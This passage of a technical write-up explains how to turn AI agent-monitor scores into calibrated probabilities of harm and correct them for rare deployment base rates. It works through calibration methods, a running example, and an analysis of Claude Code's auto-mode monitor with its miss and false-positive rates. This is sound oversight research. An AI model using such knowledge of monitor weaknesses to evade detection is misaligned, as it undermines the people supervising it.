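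Platt scaling did better on log-odds than on raw probabilities in five of the six columns. On images, using log-odds reduced the Brier score three times as much as using raw probabilities, although raw probabilities did slightly better on log loss. Smooth maps generally beat binned ones. Averaged over the three groups, Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling beat their competitors most often. Quadratic scaling adds an x² term to Platt's formula, which is the term that unequal variances produce.

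The differences on tabular data are small, though, and the 95% interval for every Brier improvement there includes zero. On the classical data, the uncalibrated predictions beat about half of the competing methods. The gains on images are much larger than their uncertainty, but the 13 image experiments use only three datasets.

Manokhin and Grønhaug applied five calibration methods to 21 classifiers on binary tasks from TabArena, which is also one of CalArena's sources. On average, Venn-Abers prediction reduced log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Platt scaling helped in 49.8% of cases, compared with 67.1% for beta calibration. In CalArena, these two methods performed almost equally when Platt scaling used log-odds, so raw-probability inputs may explain Platt scaling's weaker result in Manokhin and Grønhaug's study.

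Strong classifiers such as CatBoost often had a worse log loss after calibration. Some of the increase may have come from setting aside a calibration set, which left each classifier with less training data, rather than from the calibration maps. A developer whose monitor is already trained doesn't lose training data this way.

### Evidence from language models

The closest match to a monitor that writes down a number is *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026). Eleven small models answered multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Shen fitted the calibration maps on 200 questions per benchmark. Isotonic regression had the lower ECE in 12 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, Platt scaling in 7, and the two tied in 3. The gap was below two percentage points in 18 of the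 22.

The two methods differed much more in how many distinct confidence levels they kept. Isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one, which would leave reviewers with no ranking. Platt scaling kept every level. Shen also wanted to use the same 200 labels to compute thresholds with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The argument for that guarantee fails with isotonic regression because the same labels determine where its steps fall.

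Temperature scaling did far worse on some models. Gemma3-1B was right on 25.5% of the questions in one benchmark, and its ECE there was 68.7%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 26.2% and Platt scaling to 3.0%. Shen proves that if every stated confidence is above ½ and the accuracy is below ½, then for every temperature

ECE > ½ − accuracy

which here means at least 24.5%. In eight of the 22 combinations, the fitted temperature ran to the edge of the search range, at 100.

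*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on mathematical questions from three datasets. When confidence was the average probability of the answer's tokens, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, although the results table lists temperature scaling as Platt scaling. When confidence was the probability a model gave to its own answer being true, the paper compared isotonic regression with Platt scaling that included both slope and intercept. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in 8 combinations and isotonic regression in 6, with one tie. Much of isotonic regression's apparent advantage in the first comparison therefore probably arose because temperature scaling has no intercept.

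One of those Platt fits has a slope of −0.30, so it assigns lower probabilities to the answers in which the model was more confident. The model had answered 94% of that dataset's questions correctly, which left few errors for estimating the slope. A Platt fit to a monitor's scores could have the same fault if the calibration data contained few harmful examples.

Results are similar for confidence in code revisions. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or a histogram changed ECE by at most 0.03 and the Brier score by about 0.01, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. On customer data, *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found isotonic regression best for four of five models. Temperature scaling failed on models whose training had given extra weight to the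 rarer class. Such weighting tends to shift all the log-odds in one direction, which temperature scaling can't undo.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of dozens of language-model judges and reward models into one score per comparison. Li recommends beta calibration with a penalty on its parameters when there are enough labels. The fallback is Platt scaling, which Li calls the most robust default. Li also warns that isotonic regression overfits when scores take few distinct values and that temperature scaling can't correct lopsided errors. The advice is mostly sensible, but the data behind it look unreliable. On the LLMBar benchmark, Platt scaling left the log loss unchanged at 0.777, while temperature scaling reduced it to 0.378. The Platt fitting probably failed, because temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0. A properly fitted Platt map therefore can't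 have a higher loss than temperature scaling on the calibration data, and it should rarely do so much worse on test data.

Beta calibration's effect on JudgeBench accuracy, which rose from 74.1% to 99.9%, is also odd, because rescaling one score rarely changes accuracy that much. It would if nearly all the correct answers had the same label, since a map could then succeed by always predicting that label. The warning about few distinct values is also doubtful as stated. Isotonic regression should overfit less when there are fewer values, because it has fewer steps to fit, provided that each value has enough labels.

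### What carries over to agent monitors

None of these studies tests an agent monitor where harm is very rare. CalArena contains no language models. The language-model studies are about whether answers are right or wrong, and most of their datasets have plenty of both. Phelps and colleagues simulated base rates of about 0.2%, 2% and 11%, but they used at least 100,000 calibration examples, so even the rarest class had about 220 cases. Their scores also came from formulas instead of a monitor.

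The findings that follow from the formulas hold for any monitor. Temperature scaling can't correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, and isotonic regression gives different scores the same probability and returns some probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. When harm is rare, zeros are more common because long runs of benign actions fill the low end of the scale. The advantage of log-odds should also apply to token probabilities, which cluster near 0 and 1 much as the image classifiers' predictions do. The ranking of Platt scaling, beta calibration and Venn-Abers prediction is less likely to hold for monitors, because the differences between them are small.

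*Just Ask Jev* (2026) suggests that a detector of AI misbehaviour is likely to rank cases well but set its probabilities too high or too low overall. It used 31 benchmarks to test a model that estimates the probability of alignment failures. The model's ECE was 4.7% when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median within a single benchmark was 16.8%, compared with the 7.4% that chance alone would produce in a perfectly calibrated detector. The median AUROC was 0.905, yet the average predicted probability differed from the actual share of failures by a median of 12.5 percentage points. An intercept corrects this kind of error, so the results support fitting one for each population. The study did not compare calibration maps, so it does not show which map should include the intercept.

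### A decision procedure

A developer can go down this table and stop at the first row that applies:

| What the calibration set shows | Method | Reason | Sign that the choice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 harmful actions | Platt scaling with the slope held near a known value | There are too few cases to estimate two parameters | New labels show too much harm at high scores and too little at low ones, or the reverse |
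| A handful of distinct scores, each with about 50 labels or more | Isotonic regression with pseudo-counts | Each score has enough labels for its own estimate | The harmful shares at neighbouring scores change order in new labels |
| A clear bend in the log-odds plot | Beta calibration for a smooth bend, Venn-Abers prediction for jumps | A straight line would be wrong over whole ranges of scores | Log loss on held-out tasks is no lower than with Platt scaling |
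| A straight plot that passes through 50% at a score of 50 | Temperature scaling | Only the spread of the predictions needs correcting | The average probability differs from the harmful share on held-out tasks |
| A straight plot and a monitor that leans one way | Platt scaling on log-odds | It corrects both the spread and the lean | The slope is negative, or held-out shares depart from the line in a consistent pattern |

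**Harmful examples.** The best-known rule of thumb is to avoid isotonic regression with fewer than about 2,000 calibration cases. It comes from *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012), which tested boosted decision trees on eight problems with calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling had lower squared error than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases. The rule is misleading when harm is rare because it counts all cases, not just harmful ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 2,000 actions contains about two harmful ones. In the study by Ma and colleagues, calibration needed fewer examples on the hardest dataset because a random sample from it contained more confident errors.

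The cut-off of 20 harmful actions in the table is a rougher rule of thumb, based on arithmetic instead of experiments. In the running example, 400 harmful and 1,600 benign actions gave standard errors of about 0.05 for the slope and 0.07 for the intercept. With 20 harmful and 80 benign actions, these would be √20 times larger, or about 0.22 and 0.31. The 95% interval for the slope would then run from about 0.6 to 1.5, which is too wide to tell an overconfident monitor from an underconfident one.

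A penalty can keep the fitted slope close to a chosen value. The recipe in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) pulls Platt scaling towards a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so a small sample changes the scores only a little. That is reasonable for stated scores but risky for token log-odds. The temperatures Hu fitted to moderation models correspond to slopes between 0.11 and 0.37, so a pull towards 1 would preserve most of the overconfidence. A slope from an earlier version of the same monitor is a better target. The intercept needs at most a light penalty, because the labels are needed most to correct scores that are consistently too high or too low.

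Some evidence counts against preferring Platt scaling in small samples. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) calibrated classifiers for rare categories with only tens of labels and found that isotonic regression worked better. But the paper chose those labels by active sampling and used the calibrated scores to estimate how well a classifier performed. It did not test whether an individual probability was accurate enough to act on.

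**Distinct values.** A monitor that casts five votes has only six possible scores. The table's figure of 50 labels per score is again a rule of thumb, based on the standard error of each score's harmful share, which is at most 7 percentage points with 50 labels. If some scores have far fewer labels, Platt scaling is safer because it also uses the labels for other scores. Platt scaling is also better for a monitor with many distinct scores if reviewers will rank actions by probability.

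**Shape and lean.** A bend matters only if it is larger than chance would produce. The developer can compare Platt scaling with a map that simply gives each score band its own harmful share. For N actions in K bands, the test statistic is

G = 2N × (log loss of Platt scaling − log loss of the band shares)

If the straight line is correct and the actions are independent, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, so its average is about K − 2. Much larger values indicate a bend. Comparing the monitor's average stated probability with the harmful share is enough to detect a lean. When in doubt, the developer can fit Platt scaling, since it reduces to temperature scaling if the fitted intercept is near zero.

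Correcting for a different base rate later can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In the small set of 305 actions, plain isotonic regression gave a score of 100 a probability of 100%, which would stay at 100% after correction to a deployment base rate of 1 in 1,000. If the developer adds the two dummy actions, the benign one merges with the groups at 90 and 100. The merged group has 14 harmful actions out of 16, or 87.5%, which the correction lowers to 4.6%. Plain isotonic regression is therefore unsuitable for a developer who expects to correct the base rate. Platt scaling is especially convenient for this correction because only b changes.

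### The choice for the running example

The 2,000 evaluation actions include 400 harmful ones, so there are enough to estimate a slope. The monitor can give 101 different scores, far too many for separate estimates. Whether the log-odds plot bends is less obvious, since the band shares have a slightly lower log loss than Platt scaling. Before rounding, the difference is 0.00114, so

G = 2 × 2,000 × 0.00114 ≈ 4.6

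There is no good evidence of a bend. With five bands, and therefore three degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce a value this large about one time in five, and more often if actions from the same task resemble each other.

The lean is much clearer. Divided by 100, the scores average 34.8%, but only 20% of the actions are harmful. This rules out temperature scaling, and the coming correction to a base rate of 1 in 1,000 rules out plain isotonic regression. The developer should use Platt scaling on log-odds, with the map already fitted:

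logit(p) = 1.05·x − 1.09

Before relying on the map, the developer should refit it on four fifths of the tasks, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth held out until every task has been used for testing. Beta calibration is a useful comparison in the same test, because it would show whether the slope differs between low and high scores.

The map is still least certain at the top of the scale. At a score of 99, Platt scaling gives a 98% probability of harm when fitted on log-odds and 83% when fitted on raw scores. Among 30 labelled actions with that score, the first version predicts about 29 harmful and the second about 25, a gap of roughly two standard errors. A few dozen more labels near the top would therefore help more in choosing between them than several hundred more in the middle.

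## Correcting the probabilities for a different base rate

The fitted map gives the branch deletion a 68% probability of harm, but that figure applies only to a population like the evaluation set, where 1 action in 5 is harmful. In the deployment, 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. If nothing else differs between the two populations, the developer can correct every probability by adding the same number to its log-odds.

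### Deriving the offset

With π for the base rate, Bayes' rule in log-odds gives one equation for each population:

logit(p_eval) = logit(π_eval) + ln LR(s)

logit(p_dep) = logit(π_dep) + ln LR(s)

The likelihood ratio is the same in both equations if harmful actions get the same distribution of scores in both populations, and benign actions do too. Subtracting one equation from the other then removes it:

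logit(p_dep) = logit(p_eval) + logit(π_dep) − logit(π_eval)

The last two terms are the offset, which doesn't depend on the score. In the running example it is −6.907 + 1.386 = −5.52, which divides the odds of harm by about 250. The branch deletion's log-odds fall from 0.73 to −4.79, a probability of 0.83%, or about 1 in 120. With Platt scaling, the developer only has to change b:

logit(p) = 1.05·x − 6.61

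| Score | Probability at a base rate of 20% | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.013% |
| 30 | 12% | 0.055% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.13% |
| 70 | 45% | 0.33% |
| 85 | 68% | 0.83% |
| 90 | 77% | 1.3% |
| 99 | 98% | 14% |

The same offset applies to any other map fitted to this set. Under the rough first guess for Platt scaling (a = 0.6, b = −1.2), it lowers the probability for a score of 90 from 53% to 0.45%, and for a score of 99 from 83% to 1.9%.

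The factor of 250 is about the number of benign deployment actions that each benign evaluation action represents. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the 400 harmful actions in the evaluation set would come with 399,600 benign ones, and the 1,600 benign evaluation actions could be a random sample of those.

The corrected probabilities also have roughly the right average. For 100,000 deployment actions, the uncorrected map would predict about 14,000 harmful ones, and the corrected map about 100.

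The lower base rate leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but reduces precision. Among the 100,000 actions, a threshold of 80 would flag about 34 of the 100 harmful ones and 2,800 benign ones, so precision falls from 75% to 1.2%. Even a score of 100 now means a 26% probability of harm, so a rule that blocked only actions more likely to be harmful than not would never block anything.

### Two published versions and their assumption

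Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, write the correction with a weight for each class. For two classes, with p as the evaluation probability, it is

p_dep = w₁·p / (w₁·p + w₀·(1 − p))

where w₁ = π_dep / π_eval and w₀ = (1 − π_dep) / (1 − π_eval). In the running example, the weights are 0.005 for harm and 1.249 for no harm. Converting both sides to odds gives

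p_dep / (1 − p_dep) = (w₁ / w₀) · p / (1 − p)

and ln(w₁ / w₀) is the offset. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the result as a single fraction, which is what remains after multiplying the top and bottom of the weighted formula by π_eval·(1 − π_eval):

p_dep = π_dep · (p − p·π_eval) / (π_eval − p·π_eval + π_dep·p − π_eval·π_dep)

All three versions give the branch deletion a probability of 0.83%. The log-odds version is the easiest to check by hand and keeps its precision when probabilities are very small.

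The correction assumes prior shift, meaning that the base rate changes while the score distributions for harmful and benign actions each stay the same. Saerens and colleagues point out that this assumption is natural when people choose the examples in a dataset only by class, as in a case-control study where half the subjects have a disease and half don't. The same applies when a developer collects every known harmful action from a deployment and a random sample of the benign ones. The assumption may fail if the harmful examples are staged attacks, because these may get different scores from real ones. Strictly, the formula needs only the likelihood ratio of each score to stay the same, which is a slightly weaker condition.

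Without an assumption like this, the new base rate does not determine the new probabilities. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) makes this point about loan defaults, where banks often know the expected share of defaulters but not who they will be. Many transformations produce the required average. One is to multiply every probability by the same factor. In the running example, a factor of about 0.0073 would bring the average to 0.1%, but the top band's 75% would become 0.54% instead of 1.2%, and no action, however suspicious, could have a probability above 0.73%.

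When the assumption holds, the correction improves decisions as well as probabilities. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data with equally common classes and tested it at other base rates. Correcting for the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when one class made up 10% of cases, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%.

### Calibrate first, then add the offset

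Elkan stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities, regardless of how they are estimated, so the developer has to calibrate the score before adding the offset. Suppose a monitor's token log-odds need a temperature of 6, and an action has log-odds of 6. Dividing by 6 gives log-odds of 1, a probability of 73%, and adding −5.52 gives −4.52, or 1.1%. If the developer adds the offset first, the division shrinks the offset to −5.52/6 = −0.92, and the action gets a probability of 52%.

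Adding the offset to x before applying the map is a harder mistake to notice when the slope is near 1. In the running example, it would multiply the offset by 1.05 and give the branch deletion a probability of 0.63% instead of 0.83%. A developer who tests the code only on a monitor like this one might not notice that the order is wrong.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove that the best map for the new population is the best map for the old one followed by the base-rate correction. They also simulated a classifier whose log-odds were a quarter of the correct size and moved it from a base rate of 50% to one of 10%. They had 1,000 labels from the old population and 100 from the new one. The average squared distance from the true probabilities (lower is better) was as follows:

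| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Calibrate on the old labels, then correct | 0.0034 |
| Calibrate on the old labels, no correction | 0.019 |
| Correct the uncalibrated output | 0.026 |
| Calibrate from scratch on the 100 new labels | 0.051 |

The last result looks worse than what most developers would get, because the method calibrated by sorting scores into bins, and 100 labels allowed only about four bins. Platt scaling would probably have done much better with so few labels. The comparison of the other three results is fairer, since skipping either step made the error at least five times larger.

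### Which base rate to subtract

The base rate to subtract is the one in the population the calibration map describes, which is usually the share of harmful actions in the calibration set after any weighting (here 20%). The base rate in the monitor's training data doesn't matter, because fitting the map has already replaced it. For example, a probe trained on matched pairs, where half the actions are harmful, still needs an offset of −5.52 if its map was fitted to the 2,000 evaluation actions.

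The base rate to subtract is the weighted harmful share, 20%, rather than the 44% harmful share among the 480 actions that reviewers read. This holds even if the developer fits the map without weights, because choosing actions by score doesn't change the harmful share at each score.

Many software libraries have a class-weight option that gives the two classes equal total weight, which makes the effective base rate 50%. The logit of 50% is zero, so the offset becomes −6.91. A developer who turned on this option and still used −5.52 would make the odds of harm four times too high, and the branch deletion would get a probability of 3.2%.

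A developer who fits the map to a random sample of deployment actions doesn't need an offset. The fitted intercept already accounts for the deployment's base rate and would be about −6.61 in the running example. Subtracting another 5.52 would account for the base rate twice and give the branch deletion a probability of about 1 in 30,000. The developer can catch this error by averaging the corrected probabilities over a large batch of deployment actions and checking that the average is close to the base rate.

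### Where errors grow

The correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log-odds, but it can greatly change the size of the resulting error in the probability. An evaluation probability of 95% becomes 7% in the deployment, 99% becomes 28%, and 99.9% becomes 80%, so small differences near the top of the evaluation scale become large. At a score of 99, Platt scaling gives 98% when fitted on log-odds and 83% when fitted on raw scores. After the correction, these fall to 14% and 1.9%.

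Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, prove a limit on this growth for maps that assign one probability to each bin of scores:

deployment error ≤ 2κ · (calibration error) + 2 · (error in the weights) / (smallest weight)

Here κ is the larger class weight divided by the smaller one, which is about 250 in the running example. A limit of 500 times the calibration error is too loose to be reassuring, because it has to cover the worst case. That case occurs near 100%, where a small error in the evaluation probability can grow by a factor of up to 250. Near zero, the same error shrinks by that factor.

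The other term in the bound reflects uncertainty in the deployment base rate, which the developer usually has to estimate from a random sample of labelled actions. If harm is twice as common as assumed, all the small probabilities should be about twice as high.

The offset also can't correct a bias that the map has left in place. In the running example, the best temperature, 0.83, gives the branch deletion a probability of 89% on the evaluation set. Correcting for the base rate lowers this to 3.1%, which is still nearly four times the figure from Platt scaling.

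### Undersampling

When one class is very common, developers often discard most of its examples before training a model, a practice called undersampling. If they keep all the harmful actions and a random fraction k of the benign ones, the odds of harm in the remaining data are too high by a factor of 1/k, so the offset is ln k. In the running example k is about 0.004, so the offset is again −5.52.

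Phelps and colleagues tested how well the offset works on its own, with no calibration map. In a simulation with a base rate of about 2%, they compared it with Platt scaling on the log-odds, fitted to a million examples that nobody had undersampled. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Output of the model trained on undersampled data | Offset alone | Platt scaling on log-odds |
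|---|---|---|
| Perfect for its training data | 0 | 0.03 |
| Pushed towards 50% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| Pushed towards 0% and 100% | 5.7 | 0.31 |
| Right on average, with random errors | 0.54 | 0.51 |

An error of 5.7 points is nearly three times the average probability. Language-model monitors tend to be overconfident, so their raw outputs probably resemble those of the model with that error. Using the offset alone is reasonable only for scores that are already well calibrated, and Platt scaling did nearly as well or better even on those. Platt scaling used representative data in this comparison, so its intercept already included ln k.

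Elkan advises against rebalancing for decision trees and simple Bayesian classifiers, because changing the class proportions does little to improve what these methods learn. It is better to train on the data as they are and then set the decision threshold according to how serious each kind of error is.

### Synthetic examples

A developer with few harmful examples may want to create more. For tabular data, the standard method is SMOTE, which creates artificial members of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) used SMOTE to balance five datasets and then applied the base-rate correction to a gradient-boosting model's outputs. The ECE rose slightly, from 9.0% to 9.6%, when the correction should have lowered it. Isotonic regression on held-out labels lowered the ECE to 2.6%.

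Liu argues that interpolation changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Artificial examples fill the space between real ones, so the model learns different likelihood ratios from those in the original data. Results on an income dataset fit this explanation. Undersampling to equal classes raised the average ECE of two models from 2.2% to 12.3%, but SMOTE raised it only to 2.4%. SMOTE had apparently changed the probabilities much less than a real change of base rate would. Subtracting the full offset would then make them too low, and on this dataset the correction raised the boosting model's ECE from 3.5% to 8.2%.

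The model is probably part of the explanation too. Gradient boosting had an average ECE of 8.2% before any resampling, which no base-rate correction could have removed. Liu did not run the correction on undersampled models for comparison and calls the explanation a hypothesis.

The study also found that undersampling raised ECE from 0.8% to 39.5% on a dataset with only 34 positive cases, 1.4% of the total. Liu attributes this to the small training sets of about 50 examples. But the control experiment used a balanced sample of the same size, so it could not separate the effect of a small sample from that of a wrong base rate. A model that had learned nothing and gave every case a probability of 50% would have an ECE of 48.6%, which the offset would reduce to zero.

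For agent monitors, the nearest equivalent to SMOTE is to have a language model write variations on a few known harmful actions. The variations may well score higher or lower than real harmful actions, in which case no offset can correct the map from scores to probabilities. Copying real examples is safer for this purpose because it amounts to giving them more weight. The developer then has to calculate the offset using the base rate after copying. Ten copies of an action still contain no more information than one.

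### A real monitor: Claude Code

The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode blocks or allows an action instead of returning a score, but its verdicts also have likelihood ratios. The ratio for a block is about 208, based on Anthropic's March 2026 tests, which found a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real dangerous actions.

The monitor works in two stages. A quick filter looks at each action, and a slower check, which reasons before it answers, looks only at what the filter flags. The filter alone has a false-positive rate of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of the dangerous actions. Subtracting the rates for the full system from those for the filter gives a likelihood ratio for each of the three possible outcomes:

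| Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 208 | 68% | 17% | 2.0% |
| Flagged by the filter, then allowed | 1.3 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.013% |
| Allowed by the filter | 0.07 | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.0007% |

The three base rates are assumptions for illustration. The choice of base rate affects the result much more than sampling error does, although sampling error isn't small. The 95% interval runs from 0.29% to 0.54% for the false-positive rate and from 70% to 92% for recall. Given these intervals, the probability that a blocked action is dangerous is roughly 60–74%, 13–22% or 1.5–2.8%, depending on the base rate. The middle row of the table is the least certain, because it is based on about five dangerous actions that the filter flagged and the slower check allowed.

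The low false-positive rate contributes far more to these probabilities than the high recall does. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the full system had a recall of 94.3%. Using that recall would raise the probability at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 from 17% to 19%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 29%.

The base rate must also be measured over the actions that reach the monitor. Claude Code allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without sending them to the monitor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and only a fifth of its actions reach the monitor, including all the dangerous ones. The base rate at the monitor is then 1 in 200, and a blocked action has a 51% probability of being dangerous. The false-positive rate must be measured on the same actions, because including harmless file reads that never reach the monitor would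 make it look lower than it is.

The 52 dangerous actions are not a random sample either. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing.

Anthropic has published newer figures for dangerous actions, but no new false-positive rate. In August 2026, it reported that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%), whereas paid testers who saw the same commands stopped 143 (14%). On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the monitor, though Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic. With 89% recall and the old false-positive rate, a blocked action would have an 18% probability of being dangerous at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The probability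 would be lower if the strengthened monitor also blocks more harmless actions, which it may well do.

### Why precision does not carry over

Developers often quote a monitor's precision as if it were a fixed property. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how wrong this can be in a setting where they could check every alarm. Their detector searched the prices of stock-index futures for sudden moves caused by official economic announcements, and published calendars showed which alarms were real. They ran the same detector on three groups of dates:

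| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (employment figures) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 18.3% |

Someone who assumed that the detector's average precision on the first two groups would hold for the third would have expected 95.5%, which is 422% above the true figure. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7%, which is 3.3% below the true figure.

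The second prediction used the detector's recall on the third group itself, which nobody would know beforehand, and a false-positive rate of 36% that Huang and colleagues derived from the detector's formula. A stricter test would use only the employment dates, where the detector caught 111 of 164 announcements and raised false alarms on 11 of 36 ordinary days, a false-positive rate of 31%. Those figures give a predicted precision of 21% for the inflation dates. With only 36 ordinary days, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate alone gives a range of about 14% to 33%, but that whole range is far closer to the actual precision than 95.5% is.

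The meeting dates could not have contributed to this calculation. Every one of them had a real announcement, so the detector could not raise a false alarm there, and its perfect precision does not show how often it would raise one elsewhere.

### The ceiling set by the benign examples

An evaluation set with too few benign actions has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the developer finds a rule that flags half of the harmful actions in the running example and none of the 1,600 benign ones. Its precision on the evaluation set is 100%. But a monitor with a small false-positive rate could also get through 1,600 benign actions without an error. If its true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm among N independent benign actions is (1 − f)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

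f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 1,600 actions the limit is 0.19%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the highest probability of harm that the developer can defend is then

0.5 × 0.001 / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.0019 × 0.999) ≈ 21%

The true probability may be much higher, but the evaluation set can't show it. A single false alarm would raise the limit on f to 0.30% and lower the ceiling to 14%. To defend higher probabilities, the developer needs many more benign actions:

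| Benign actions with no false alarm | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Highest defensible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 21% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50% |
| 54,000 | 0.006% | 90% |

The highest probability the developer can defend is even lower for the rarest scores. If 20 of the 400 harmful actions scored 99 or more and no benign action did, recall at that threshold would be 5%, and the developer could defend a probability of only 2.6%. Platt scaling gives a score of 99 a probability of 14%, but that number depends mostly on the assumption that the straight line continues to the top of the scale.

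More harmful examples would barely raise these ceilings, because they only make the recall estimate more precise. Benign actions are much easier to collect. The developer can run the monitor on tens of thousands of ordinary deployment actions and count the false alarms by having reviewers read only the few actions it flags. When harm is this rare, nearly all the unflagged actions are benign.

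## Estimating how common harmful actions are in deployment

The running example uses an assumed deployment base rate of 1 in 1,000. A real developer has to estimate this rate, and any error in the estimate carries over to the harm probabilities.

### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct method is to sample deployment actions at random, have people label them, and use the fraction labeled harmful as the estimate. This takes many labels. If reviewers find no harmful actions among n, the 95% upper bound on the base rate is about 3/n, so even after 3,000 actions with none harmful, the bound is only down to 0.1%. If they find 10 harmful actions among 10,000, the estimate is 0.1% and the 95% interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%, which is within a factor of about two of the estimate.

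Reviewers also miss problems. In *Catching One in Five*, a study of an agent that takes food and drink orders, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label the same 80 conversations. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, so the less thorough of the two found at most 9 of 15. If reviewers catch a share r of harmful actions, the bound after n clean reviews is 3/(n·r). With r = 60%, 3,000 clean reviews only show that the rate is below 0.17%.

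### Letting the score choose what to review

The developer can draw suspicious actions more often and correct for it with weights, as when reviewing a calibration set. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has done this daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. It estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a policy. For an agent, the method has three steps:

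1. Give each action a weight w = s^γ + ε. Here s is the suspicion score, γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small positive number that gives every action some chance of selection.
2. Draw actions with probability p = w / (sum of all weights) and label them.
3. Estimate the base rate as Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ), where y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a benign one.

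(Pinterest also multiplies each weight by the number of views, which an agent developer can leave out because each action counts once.)

Suppose the running example's deployment has 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and reviewers label 3,000. If every action has the mean score of its band, the results to expect are these:

| Sampling | Harmful actions found | Standard error, as a share of the base rate |
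|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 58% |
| In proportion to the score (γ = 1) | 7 | 46% |
| In proportion to the squared score (γ = 2) | 11 | 66% |

Sampling actions with weights equal to their squared scores finds the largest number of harmful actions but gives a worse estimate than random sampling. Seven or eight of the 100 harmful actions have scores near 10, so their squared weights make them very unlikely to be drawn. If one is drawn, it counts as about 410 harmful actions in the estimate.

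Pinterest's simulation had the same problem at a higher setting of γ. With a base rate of 0.5%, γ = 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling that ignored the score. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items violated the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. In production, where γ is 1, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

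Because the score is used only to choose what gets labelled, a deteriorating monitor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly degraded score, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

Pinterest uses a language model to label content, which makes tens of thousands of labels a day affordable. The model makes mistakes, and false positives distort the estimate most when violations are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would give an estimate of 0.19%.

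### Correcting the flag rate

A developer who knows a monitor's error rates can try to remove their effect. The share of deployment actions that the monitor flags has two parts:

flag rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

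The flag rate comes from deployment logs and the other two numbers from labelled data, so the method needs no new labels if the old error rates still hold.

It works well when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them, with a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%, and the correction changed the estimate only to 26.5%. The paper credits the low false-positive rate, but the main reason is that false alarms and misses cancel when the base rate equals

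false-positive rate / (1 − recall + false-positive rate)

which is about 25% for this classifier. If only 0.1% of skills had flaws, it would still flag 5.9% of them.

For rare harm, the result depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 83% flags 0.5% of deployment actions:

| False-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.40% | 0.12% |
| 0.45% | 0.06% |
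| 0.50% | 0 |

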